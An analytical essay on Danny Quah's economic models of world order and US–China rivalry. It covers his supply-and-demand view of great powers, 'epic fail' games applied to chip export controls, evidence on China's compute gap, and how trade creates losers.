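# Danny Quah on US–China Rivalry, Technology Competition and Decoupling

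## Who Quah is and how he models world order, to 2021

Danny Quah is a Malaysian-born British economist at the National University of Singapore who applies supply and demand, game theory and the study of trade prices to the rivalry between the United States and China. He writes about the other states, which hold about four-fifths of the world's people, and how far they can shape the international rules they live under, whereas most analysis of the rivalry concerns what Washington and Beijing want and fear. He began around 2015 with a simple market model. Quah (2026) argues that smaller states could keep an international order running without a leading power, an arrangement he calls "G-minus".

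In *Not Zero Sum*, Quah (2021) defines world order as the community of nations together with the norms, conventions and rules that guide how they behave towards each other. Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies, here the US and China. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale abroad of listed goods and know-how, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss, and positive-sum when all sides can gain.

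For more than four decades American governments tried to draw China into the world economy. Richard Nixon wrote in 1967 that the United States could not leave China "forever outside the family of nations", and went to Beijing in 1972. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American support. The policy changed in 2018, when the Trump administration put tariffs on a large share of Chinese imports. The Biden administration kept most of them and in October 2022 added broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Its officials still rejected the word "decoupling", and the retired Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan (2024) noted in *Great Power Competition in the Twenty-First Century* that trade between the two countries exceeded $690 billion in 2022.

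### From growth economics to the centre of gravity

Quah came to international relations from economics. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1986, taught at MIT, and moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1991. He moved to Singapore in 2016 and was dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy from 2018 to 2025. The publications in his curriculum vitae (Quah, 2026) are mostly about growth, income distribution and statistical method. He and Olivier Blanchard wrote a much-cited 1989 paper on separating demand shocks from supply shocks in national output. In the 1990s he studied whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, and used the phrase "twin peaks" to describe a world divided into a rich cluster and a poor cluster.

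Quah came to world politics through a measurement. *The global economy's shifting centre of gravity* (Quah, 2011) computed the average location of all economic activity on Earth, weighting each place by its GDP. In 1980 the centre lay in the middle of the Atlantic, between the rich economies on either side. By 2008 it had moved about 5,000 km east, to a point east of Helsinki, because China and the rest of East Asia had grown so fast. *The Economist* later featured Quah's projection of the centre's path. According to LSE's *Danny Quah's The Great East Shift featured in The Economist's eye-catching statistical* (2015), the centre was due to reach the Iranian city of Bandar-e Mahshahr in 2015 and to end up between India and China by 2050.

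It is an average, so it can fall where nobody lives or produces anything. It also moves when Asia grows, even if America loses nothing. The study therefore documents a shift in economic weight but leaves open what follows from it. Kausikan (2023), in *Will the 21st Century Be Asian?*, warns against assuming that economic weight translates directly into political and strategic influence. Quah was more willing to make that connection. In Project Syndicate's *The Geopolitics of Populism* (2016), he and Kishore Mahbubani, another former Singaporean diplomat, argued that geopolitical change, more than income inequality, lay behind the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory, because the old transatlantic powers could feel their control slipping.

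### A market for world order

Quah's first essay on the demand and supply of world order dates from December 2015. He set out the model most fully in *Economics for the global economic order* (Armstrong and Quah 2026), written with Shiro Armstrong of the Australian National University. In the model, the great powers, today the US and China, supply world order. They set and enforce international rules, settle disputes when diplomacy fails, act as lender and consumer of last resort, and steady the financial system, partly by providing a reserve currency. These services have large economies of scale, so small states cannot afford to produce them. Great powers can, and do so out of self-interest, but they supply only as much as suits them, which is less than the world as a whole would want.

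All other countries make up the demand side. Quah calls them Third Nations, meaning states that are not on the front line of great power rivalry. They use the services and give something in return, which Quah (2021), in *A Thucydides Fallacy*, calls "tribute". He has in mind soft power, prestige or the prospect of an alliance.

Each Third Nation is a price-taker, a buyer too small to change the price by itself. Quah argues that price-takers still matter as a group. If all shoppers want more bread, for example, bakers bake more, even though no single shopper can change the price.

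Quah draws the supply and demand curves without numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative and not his. Q is the quantity of order and P is its price. If supply is Q = P and demand is Q = 10 − P, the curves meet at a price of 5 and a quantity of 5. If Third Nations then want more order at every price, so that demand becomes Q = 12 − P, both price and quantity rise to 6. The world has more order even though the great powers' supply curve has not changed.

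If the great powers instead supply 5 units whatever the price, the same rise in demand pushes the price to 7 and leaves the quantity at 5. Third Nations hand over more tribute and get nothing extra in return.

In general, if supply rises by *s* units for each unit increase in price and demand falls by *d*, an upward shift in demand raises the quantity of order by *s*/(*s* + *d*) of that shift. This fraction is a half when *s* and *d* both equal 1, which is why two extra units of demand brought one extra unit of order, and zero when *s* is zero. The argument therefore depends on the elasticity of supply, or how strongly great powers respond to what others offer them. Quah recognises this, and the thesis of *Shifting the Great Powers* (Quah, 2023) is that their behaviour is elastic with respect to what Third Nations do.

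He overreaches in a footnote to that paper, on the extreme case of a single supplier. He writes that a monopolist always picks the output at which the elasticity of demand equals 1 (a one percent rise in price loses one percent of sales), whatever its costs, so demand alone explains the outcome. This is true only if an extra unit costs nothing to supply. Facing the demand curve Q = 10 − P, a monopolist with no costs sells 5 units at a price of 5, where the elasticity is 1. If each unit costs 2, it sells 4 units at a price of 6, where the elasticity is 1.5. The footnote would be nearly right for a service with a huge fixed cost and almost no running cost, which may describe a reserve currency but hardly describes enforcing a border.

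Quah also wants the buyers to organise. In 2017 he told an audience that small states might reshape world order much as ordinary commuters had driven down taxi fares through ride-sharing, according to *Large States and Small States in a Changing World Order* by the Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA). The analogy is loose, since fares fell largely because new firms entered the market and increased supply. For Southeast Asia, his buyers' group is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

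But a bloc that bargains over price is no longer a price-taker, and it usually gets a lower price by buying less. With the starting curves above, one buyer acting for all Third Nations would take about 3.3 units of order at a price of 3.3, both lower than before. Organised buyers can raise the quantity when the seller is already holding supply back, and Quah seems to have this case in mind when he speaks of monopolists and oligopolists. He does not separate this case from the first.

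A harder problem is that many of these services are global public goods, which benefit all nations, as safe shipping routes do. A country that gives no tribute can still use the routes. Each small state therefore has a reason to leave providing tribute to others, so the demand that reaches the great powers understates what Third Nations would be willing to give. *Not Zero Sum* lists collective action and global public goods as outstanding problems and calls them "intractable".

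### Against Thucydides, and against choosing sides

In the short essay *A Thucydides Fallacy*, Quah applied the model to a current dispute. *The Diplomat* published it in July 2019, and he republished it in June 2021 with a new introduction on Joe Biden's presidency. The 2019 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore, prompted the essay. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong said there that the US needed to accept China's rise. Bonnie Glaser, an American scholar of Asia, replied that the region's real choice was between shared rules that everyone upholds and a world where the strong bully the weak. Quah took this to mean that the region had only two options, both defined by the side making the offer: join the Americans and get the rule of law, or join the others and get arbitrary power.

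Behind such offers he sees an old assumption. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of modern realism (the school that explains world politics by the power of states), put it in economic terms in 1979: a theory of international politics based on Malaysia and Costa Rica would be as ridiculous as a theory of oligopoly based on an industry's minor firms. Quah's answer is that Waltz has looked at one side of the market. Malaysia and Costa Rica are not minor firms in the industry, they are its customers, and no economist works out what an industry will sell without looking at its customers. To leave them out is what he calls the Thucydides fallacy. (The better-known "Thucydides trap" is a different idea, that a rising power and a ruling power tend to end up at war.)

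This is a good reply to Waltz's analogy. It is less obviously a reply to Thucydides, who was describing coercion, because a coerced customer cannot walk out of the shop. Quah addresses this problem with a story about bandits. Roving bandits plunder and move on, but some settle and find that they gain more by protecting farmers and taking a share of every harvest. In the same way, he argues, great powers will treat small states with respect once those states generate enough value to be worth protecting, out of self-interest and "not because of rule of law". The story explains why a strong party might restrain itself, but it makes good treatment depend on being rich or useful, which gives little reassurance to a poor country with little to offer.

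Quah also has an objection to picking sides that does not depend on the bandits. In *Shifting the Great Powers* he argues that "choice is not agency". A real choice widens a government's options, but "China or the US?" ignores nearly everything it might want except its alignment. A country that leans two-thirds towards one power and one-third towards the other has the same problem, because it still describes itself entirely in terms of those two. *A Thucydides Fallacy* recommends that countries act like sensible shoppers, who distrust the advertising, weigh the costs and benefits of each offer, and combine offers.

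The *Not Zero Sum* slides, from an October 2021 talk to a working group of the International Economic Association, criticize the picture of world order that makes the rivalry look unavoidable. Ranking nations on a single ladder of power makes the contest zero-sum by construction, because a country can climb only if another drops. In a market, by contrast, both sides of a trade can gain. Quah had once used the ranking himself. *Who's Afraid of a Changing World Order?* (Quah 2017) opens by explaining world order as "who's number 1 in the world, who's number 2", then adds that the instability and lost respect that come with first place may outweigh its benefits to a state. By 2021, his definition of world order no longer included the ranking.

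Modelling world order differently does not change what governments want, though. If leaders in Washington and Beijing care about rank for its own sake, their contest over it stays zero-sum however much their countries trade. Quah partly concedes this in his 2021 introduction to *A Thucydides Fallacy*, where he observes that Biden's and Trump's voters agreed on one thing, that China was a dangerous rival to America's position.

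Quah uses historical cases as evidence that great powers do bend. His slides list, among others, the Berlin Wall, where East Germany's leaders pressed a reluctant Moscow to close the border, and Nicaragua's suit against the United States at the International Court of Justice. The suit is an odd choice, since Nicaragua won in 1986 but Washington refused to comply. *Shifting the Great Powers* adds the Non-Aligned Movement, which helped turn world opinion against apartheid and colonial rule, and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states had joined that treaty by 2022. The US had not, but that year Biden reversed Trump's policy and committed to destroying American stocks. This is Quah's best example, because a power outside the treaty moved towards its terms. The shift did not last long, as Biden approved sending such mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Quah picked all these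 cases because something moved, and he includes no failures for comparison, so they show that supply is sometimes elastic but not how elastic it usually is.

### The realist reply

Kausikan offers the most useful opposing view, partly because he agrees with Quah on so much. His *ASEAN's Agency in the Midst of Great Power Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is adapted from a talk he gave in October 2020. In it he writes that there is always some agency, even in dire circumstances. He calls the Thucydides trap "a particularly foolish theory" and thinks across-the-board decoupling is improbable. He, too, expects most countries to refuse a single alignment and side with different partners on different issues.

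Kausikan disagrees with Quah about what order is. He argues that states compete because they are sovereign, and that the two decades after 1989, when American dominance hid the competition, were abnormal. In his words, we are back to a time "where the contest defines the order". On this view, order is whatever balance the rivals have reached, rather than something produced for customers, and small states have room to move within it because the rivals check each other. Kausikan adds that Asia's prosperity depends on American power and that without the US nothing would balance China. Quah would read that as a customer's case for keeping two suppliers in business. That reading works well enough unless the suppliers would rather damage each other than serve anyone, a possibility Quah examined from 2022 under the name "epic fail".

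ASEAN's record raises doubts about the idea of a buyers' group. In 2012 it failed for the first time to agree on a joint communiqué, because Cambodia would not compromise over the South China Sea. ASEAN agreed on six principles within the week, so Kausikan does not take the failure as proof that ASEAN is powerless, but he calls the resulting consensus weak.

Robert Wade, a political economist at LSE, objected from the other direction as the discussant at Quah's lecture there in December 2020. According to Juhi Chanchalani, a student who wrote up the event, Quah thought some countries were too small ever to provide public goods to the world. Wade answered that the existing order had trapped countries in low-income production. If Wade is right, the market has partly determined which countries are suppliers and which are customers, and a model that takes this division as given leaves out a grievance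 that many poor countries put first.

### What could price and quantity measure?

Quah wrote in 2017 that "predictions go wrong" without the elasticities of supply and demand. Estimating them requires a numerical measure for each axis of the diagram.

Quantity is the easier of the two to measure. One could count the trade disputes that states settle under agreed rules, the emergency credit available to a country in a financial crisis, or the barriers that governments put up, with more barriers indicating less order. Quah (2026), in *Correlated Trade and Geopolitics Driving a Fractured World Order*, cites a threefold rise in international trade restrictions between 2019 and 2022, which is at least a sign of less order. Combining such measures into one total is harder, because a Chinese development loan and an American naval patrol are different products, and some buyers would consider one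 of them harmful.

Price is harder to measure, because tribute has no stated amount. Possible proxies are military bases granted to the patron, United Nations votes that follow the patron's, reserves held in its currency and public approval of it in opinion polls. These need not move together, since a state can host an American base while its public's trust in America falls.

Data on both the quantity of order and the tribute per unit would not be enough to identify the supply and demand curves. Suppose the quantity of order fell between 2019 and 2022. If the tribute that Third Nations gave for each unit rose over the same years, the more likely cause is that the great powers cut supply; if it fell, demand had probably weakened. When both curves move at once, the data alone cannot show how much each contributed. Blanchard and Quah tackled this problem for national output in 1989 by assuming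 that demand shocks have no lasting effect on output while supply shocks can. Neither *A Thucydides Fallacy* nor *Not Zero Sum* proposes a comparable assumption for world order, or estimates either curve.

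## Chips, export controls and outcomes worse than zero-sum, 2022–2023

Quah's market for world order assumes that the great powers care more about serving customers than about hurting each other. In an October 2023 working paper, Armstrong and Quah asked what happens when this assumption fails. Armstrong and Tiberghien (2026) published the paper as a chapter in *At the Brink?*, a collection on Asia and the world economy.

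Armstrong and Quah argue that people who call the US–China rivalry zero-sum are too optimistic. A zero-sum contest at least has a winner, whereas they think that both powers are losing, along with everyone else. They call this an epic fail, an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than a feasible alternative that is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome that no side can improve on by changing course alone. The best-known example of an epic fail is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if neither had.

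Armstrong and Quah trace the problem to a shift from economic to security competition between nations. A country competing economically gets ahead by raising its own productivity through schools, research and infrastructure, which also benefits others. In security competition, only relative position counts, and a country gets ahead by holding rivals down, for instance by keeping frontier technologies from them. Armstrong and Quah think both powers could gain from collaborating on technology, but that the contest to be number one has crowded out such gains.

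### From Smoot-Hawley to the chip controls

Their main historical case is the 1930s, when world output fell by 15 percent. The United States raised tariffs on tens of thousands of goods in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, and other countries retaliated with their own barriers. Economists still dispute how much damage the Act did. Armstrong and Quah cite estimates that America's large losses came from the retaliation. This is what one would expect in an epic fail, where the first restriction does little harm to the country that imposes it but the retaliation makes everyone poorer.

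Their counterexample is Dwight Eisenhower, who in the 1950s backed open trade as a weapon against the Soviet Union. In that case, rivalry pushed the US towards a policy that also benefited others. They contrast this with US policy in Asia after the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, when Washington's arrangements gave Japan privileged access to the American market but included no multilateral rules. They overstate Eisenhower's success when they write that he brought the US into the Organization for Trade Cooperation, a proposed body to run the postwar trade agreement, the GATT. He asked Congress to approve membership, but it never did, and the body never came into existence. The GATT carried on without it, so the error doesn't undermine their broader point about Cold War motives.

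The GATT kept most trade disputes apart from military ones. Its Article XXI let a country restrict trade for national security, on the unwritten understanding that nobody would abuse the exception. Armstrong and Quah think this understanding has collapsed. When the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, replied that the WTO should not second-guess such decisions. Armstrong and Quah also blame China for using trade to extract political concessions, and for subsidies and forced technology transfers that existing rules handle badly.

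Armstrong and Quah give chips about a paragraph in their paper. They describe the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022 as a blow to the rules-based order. Their strongest objection is that allies that stay in the advanced chip business with China now risk American sanctions. They do not estimate any costs. Saunders, of Australia's Department of Finance, reported that when Armstrong presented the paper to officials in Canberra, the discussion turned to the "false trade-off" between prosperity and security. The trade-off probably is false for many goods, but it is harder to dismiss for a chip that earns the seller money and may also help train the buyer's military AI.

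### A chip-trade game

Armstrong and Quah do not write out a game for chips, so the numbers here are illustrative. Two powers each decide whether to keep the chip trade open or restrict it. If both keep it open, each gets 3. If only one restricts it, the other gets 0 and the restricting power gets 4, because it gains a technological lead and still has access to the other's market and materials. If both restrict it, each gets 1.

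If its rival stays open, a power gets 4 by restricting and 3 by staying open. If its rival restricts, it gets 1 by restricting and 0 by staying open. Restricting is better in both cases, so both powers restrict and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed open.

In a zero-sum game the total never changes, so no alternative could leave both sides better off. Here the total falls from 6 to 2. Quah (2024), in *Economic Principles for A New World Order of Multipolarity and Multilateralism*, gives a zero-sum example in which two powers compete for the loyalty of one easily flattered helper. Both flatter him and neither gains an edge, but neither would have done better if both had kept quiet. Quah advises leaving such contests alone. Two months later, Quah (2024) used the term less carefully in *Small State Leadership*, writing that side payments could lift the great powers out of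 "zero-sum gridlock".

Overfishing is Armstrong and Quah's example of an epic fail that is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fleets share a fishery, and each unit of fishing effort earns 12 minus the total effort of both. If each puts in 3 units, both earn 18. But a fleet whose rival puts in 3 does best with 4.5, and the two settle at 4 units each, earning 16. Both lose, as with chips, but neither fleet has a choice that is best whatever the other does. If the rival put in 6, for example, the best reply would be 3. A small charge on fishing therefore reduces the catch a little, while in the chip game a reward for staying open has no effect until it exceeds 1, when staying open becomes each side's best choice. That threshold is why a "nudge" is appealing.

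All this assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff, but Armstrong and Quah describe each side as "accepting loss to itself as long as the other side is disadvantaged". Suppose each power subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. When *w* is below 1, the game is still an epic fail, because both powers prefer mutual openness to mutual restriction, but the reward needed to keep each power open rises from 1 to 1 + 3*w*. If each cares half as much about its rival's loss as about its own gain, that reward is 2.5. At *w* = 1, only the gap between their payoffs counts, so mutual openness and mutual restriction both score zero and the game is zero-sum.

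### The call for an intervention

On 5 April 2023 the American businessman Maurice Greenberg and a group of foreign policy and economic experts published an open letter urging Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to repair relations. Quah replied two weeks later in the *South China Morning Post* with *Global intervention may be necessary to pull the US and China back*, arguing that the rest of the world should intervene if the two governments could not settle their differences.

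Quah's model of statesmanship is Richard Nixon's opening to Mao Zedong, made while China was in the Cultural Revolution and exporting communism. In the longer version, *Shifting the Great Powers*, he added that America could be far richer if it let China go on making iPhones and green energy equipment. He listed technology among the disputes but did not discuss chip controls. He also cited Thebes, which broke Spartan power at the Battle of Leuctra some three decades after Sparta had defeated Athens. Thebes is a strange precedent for a peaceful intervention, because it won by fighting and Alexander the Great burnt it down about forty years later.

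The essay does not explain why Washington or Beijing would listen. Armstrong and Quah go somewhat further in their chapter. They ask Third Nations to stop talking about a single number one nation, isolate the disputes that really are zero-sum, write rules from the bottom up and keep to multilateral rules even when the great powers break them. They also propose a new version of the 1955 Bandung Conference of Asian and African states. These steps might change what leaders think is at stake, but they do not directly remove the advantage of restricting alone.

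### What a side payment would have to do

In *Economic Principles* Quah sets out a game in which two powers gain 100 each if both cooperate and lose 100 each if both confront. If only one confronts, it gains 101 and the other loses 101. He proposes that other nations pay the two powers 1.1 percent "in favour of Cooperate". If that means each power receives 1.1 units for cooperating, whatever its rival does, then cooperating is always the better choice. It yields 101.1 rather than 101 when the rival cooperates, and −99.9 rather than −100 when the rival confronts. The other nations would have to pay both powers every time both cooperate.

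Four months later, in the August 2024 draft of *Correlated Trade and Geopolitics Driving a Fractured World Order*, Quah (2024) wrote that the payments might not be needed in the cooperative outcome, as long as their availability was guaranteed. He did not specify who would collect them or when. They are most naturally read as insurance, paid to a power that stays open while its rival imposes restrictions.

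If Third Nations in the chip game promise 2 to a side left open alone, staying open against a restricting rival yields 2 instead of 0. That beats the 1 from restricting back, so mutual restriction is no longer stable. But restricting against an open rival still yields 4, which beats the 3 from staying open. One power therefore restricts, the other stays open, and Third Nations pay the open side 2 in every round. In another equilibrium, each power restricts at random half the time, so both restrict in a quarter of rounds. Quah claims only that the bad equilibrium disappears, which is right if random choices are left aside. But one-sided restriction replaces it, and the same happens with his own numbers, because 101 beats 100.

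| Arrangement | Both open | One restricts alone (restricting side, open side) | Both restrict | Stable result | Third Nations pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Both restrict | 0 |
| 2 to a side left open alone | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | One restricts | 2 |
| 1.5 to any side that stays open | 4.5, 4.5 | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 | Both open | 3 |
| 1.5 moved from a lone restricter to the open side | 3, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | Both open | 0 |

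The last row shows that a guarantee can end the gridlock without ever being used, if the offender pays. Third Nations would have to fine a great power, or organise enough retaliation to have the same effect. WTO dispute settlement was meant to work roughly this way, but since 2019 the American veto on new appeal judges has stopped it from enforcing its rulings on all members.

The payment under the April rule also looks small because of the numbers Quah chose. In his game the temptation to confront is worth one percent of the gain from cooperating, compared with a third in the chip game. Quah accepts that buying off some rivalries would cost outsiders too much. His example of a successful nudge, the landmine treaty, involved approval rather than money. Quah (2025), in *Multilateralism Can Survive the Loss of Consensus*, still recommends that smaller nations nudge the great powers out of a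 prisoner's dilemma, but no longer mentions a payment.

Openness can also last if the two powers face the same choice every year and each answers a restriction by restricting for good. A power that cheats then earns 4 once and 1 every year after, instead of a steady 3, so openness holds if each power values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. *Economic Principles* leaves repeated games for later work. In October 2024, Quah suggested that credible outside inspectors could publish breaches of arms, climate or tariff agreements (Quah 2024). Inspectors would change nothing in a game played once, but in a repeated game they would let each side respond to what the other has actually done. Inspection seems a better role for small states than paying superpowers, though chips are small and easy to smuggle, so inspectors could miss breaches.

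### "Semiconductor Math"

Quah's only piece devoted to chips, *Semiconductor Math* (2023), is a short post that he tagged as sarcasm. In it, he imagines a planner in charge of the whole planet who must decide where to make its most important component. The planner puts 90 percent of the most advanced production in Taiwan, which is the focus of US–China rivalry and had 114 earthquakes in the previous year. The planner then puts 44 percent of memory chipmaking in South Korea, next to a secretive state with nuclear missiles. Finally, "in an abundance of caution", the planner has the Netherlands supply all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

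The joke is about geography, and if it supports any policy, it supports diversification, which the CHIPS Act partly funds. This is in tension with *Economic Principles*, where Quah complains that the Act can seem designed to damage competitors as much as to raise American productivity. The two positions are compatible if he objects to the motive and not to the new factories, but he does not say so. Quah is also not arguing against export controls in the post. Concentration makes such controls effective, because a government that can persuade the Netherlands to block exports can cut off the only supply of a machine.

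Washington persuaded the Netherlands, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Both countries are Third Nations by Quah's definition. They had more leverage over the chip dispute than almost any other country, and they used it to tighten the restrictions. Armstrong and Quah note that some larger Third Nations had joined in containing China, but their proposals rely on Third Nations doing the opposite.

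### The controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export to China chips above set levels of computing speed and data transfer, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that transferred data more slowly. In October 2023 the department changed the thresholds to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

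Donald Trump's second administration has repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review for such chips. The direction changed again in November 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, Washington and the American AI companies moved that month against three things Chinese developers relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own.

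The official case for the controls is military. Advanced chips can help design weapons, run surveillance and train AI for the armed forces, and once a chip is in China the seller cannot control who uses it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America needed the largest lead possible. In Armstrong and Quah's terms this is pure security competition, which is not irrational if the technology could decide a war. Quah himself has said little about the controls. *Economics Cannot Be Relied On To Bring About Peace* (Quah, 2026) only lists technology restrictions, along with tariffs, sanctions and industrial policy, as central instruments of American strategy.

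### Whether the controls slow China

The clearest evidence that they do comes from hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The research group Epoch AI, in its data centre directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026), estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. One site can't represent a whole country, but national figures also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia,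 and argue that the controls block Huawei's main ways of catching up.

Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

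China's chipmakers were already behind before 2022, so the existence of a gap does not prove that the controls held them back. A better test is to compare China's position with what it would be without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the controls set China back by two or three years of domestic production.

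The export controls also leak. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), relayed an estimate that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This access helps to explain why Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips, and why the November measures on rented chips may matter more than another chip threshold. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the models' lag could now reach nine months. Parekh puts the earlier lag at three to six months.

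Meanwhile, China is finding substitutes. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips, notably Huawei's Ascend, as already running popular models and beginning to train them. But training a model is harder than running one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

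Most of this evidence fits a costly but real American advantage better than an epic fail. It resembles the outcome of the chip game in which only one side imposes restrictions, since China is short of computing power, American companies lose sales, and the US keeps a lead. In an epic fail, the US would also be worse off, by its own reckoning, than under open trade. The hardware estimates measure China's shortfall, so they cannot show whether the US is worse off.

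The evidence on substitution suggests an epic fail, though only over a longer period. *Economic Principles* gives techno-nationalism as an example of such a failure, with nations repeating each other's expensive experiments and not sharing the results. Huawei is spending heavily to rebuild what Nvidia already sells, and Nvidia may not win back the Chinese developers who move to Ascend. If Chinese chips eventually catch up, America will have given up those sales and still lost its lead.

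China's retaliation best fits the idea of an outcome worse than zero-sum, because both sides restricted trade and both bore costs. China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and added rare earths in 2025, which threatened car and electronics factories well beyond the two countries. Yet in October 2025 Trump and Xi met around a regional summit in South Korea, a Third Nation, and suspended their newest measures for a year. These included China's latest rare earth rules and an American rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. They did this without outside inducement, after each had seen what the other could do, which is how restraint arises in a repeated game.

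## Why trade with China became a source of conflict, 2024 to early 2025

In their work on epic fails, Armstrong and Quah still assumed that trade held countries together while security fears pulled them apart. In 2024, Quah dropped this assumption and argued that trade itself was helping to drive the US and China apart, so more trade would not repair the relationship.

### Two eras

In *China's Rise and the International Economic Order*, Quah (2024) divides the last half-century at 2010. He argues that between 1980 and 2010, economics and geopolitics both encouraged countries to integrate. Economists expected every country to gain from trade through comparative advantage, the principle that a country benefits by specialising in what it does relatively well, even if a rival does everything better. Governments also expected countries to become more democratic as they grew richer, so trading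 with China seemed to make both strategic and economic sense. Bill Clinton said in 2000 that China's attempts to control the internet were like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

After 2010 both forces reversed. China grew rich without becoming democratic, and in 2018 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, named great power competition as the main focus of American security policy. Meanwhile many Americans came to blame Chinese competition for the lost jobs and closed factories known as the China shock. Quah adds that as other countries prospered, the US received a smaller share of the benefits of the open trading system, and so had less reason to maintain it.

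Quah contrasts this with what he calls "the IMF view". Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in 2023 that fragmentation could eventually cut world GDP by up to 7 percent, or $7.4 trillion, about the combined output of France and Germany. Her deputy, Gita Gopinath, warned that even the winners could end up with a larger slice of a much smaller pie. On this view, the cost of decoupling should restrain governments.

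Quah accepts that the cost of fragmentation is large but doubts that it restrains anyone. *Economic Principles* argues that governments answer to their own countries, not to the world, and that each may feel it can leave the cost to others. This doesn't fit well with the paper's own model of trade. In the model, two countries that trade get 100 each. If one closes its borders, it gets 90 and the open one gets 95, and if both close, each loses 100. Staying open is always the better choice, so a country that closes is hurting itself, not free-riding. Quah's better argument is about divisions within each country, where the people who lose from trade tend to notice it more than the people who gain.

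The year 2010 is also an awkward date for the break. Quah chose it because the world economy was then emerging from the financial crisis, but most estimates put the job losses from Chinese competition before 2011, in the period when, by his account, economics was still pulling the world together. The political reaction may have lagged behind the job losses, but he offers no evidence of a delay.

### How trade creates losers

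Suppose an American shirt sells for the price of two bushels of wheat, and trade opens with a country where a shirt costs one bushel. The American price falls towards one bushel. People who buy shirts gain, as do wheat farmers, whose crop now buys more shirts. The country as a whole gains too, but shirtmakers lose because each shirt now buys less wheat. If the price had not changed, trade would have had no effect. Quah concludes that trade always leaves some producers worse off unless somebody compensates them.

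This holds whether trade raises or lowers inequality. Inequality rises if the shirtmakers were poor and falls if they were the richest people in the country, but rich shirtmakers will still oppose trade and may be better at lobbying. The trade balance makes no difference either, since the shirtmakers would lose just as much if the US paid for every imported shirt with wheat. Quah goes too far when he writes that trade "always entails a China Shock", because a shirtmaker who can also buy cheaper foreign cloth may gain overall.

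His evidence is a chart of American import prices from December 2003 to 2024.

| | Price change | Change relative to US consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from China | +0.5% | −39% |
| Imports from Mexico | +49% | −10% |
| Imports from Canada | +68% | +2% |
| US consumer prices | +65% | 0% |

The right-hand column divides each import index by the consumer index. For China the result is 1.005 / 1.65, or about 0.61, so Chinese goods became about 39 percent cheaper relative to what Americans buy in general. Quah argues that consumers welcomed this, while workers in rival industries faced overwhelming competition.

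### What the price index leaves out

The consumer index in the chart excludes food and energy, so it consists mostly of services such as rent and medical care. Service prices rose much faster than those of manufactured goods, wherever the goods were made. Part of the 39 percent therefore reflects the gap between goods and services rather than between Chinese and American goods. A better comparison would use American factory prices for the same products. The Canadian figure has a different problem, because it includes oil.

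Quah finds the flat Chinese line especially striking because China moved from toys and textiles to machinery over the period. But official import price indexes follow the same item from month to month and link in new items as old ones disappear, so they do not compare a toy in 2003 with a laptop in 2024. The move into electronics may have held the index down, since electronics of a given quality get cheaper almost everywhere. The index also leaves out tariffs, so it does not include the extra Americans have paid for many Chinese goods since 2018.

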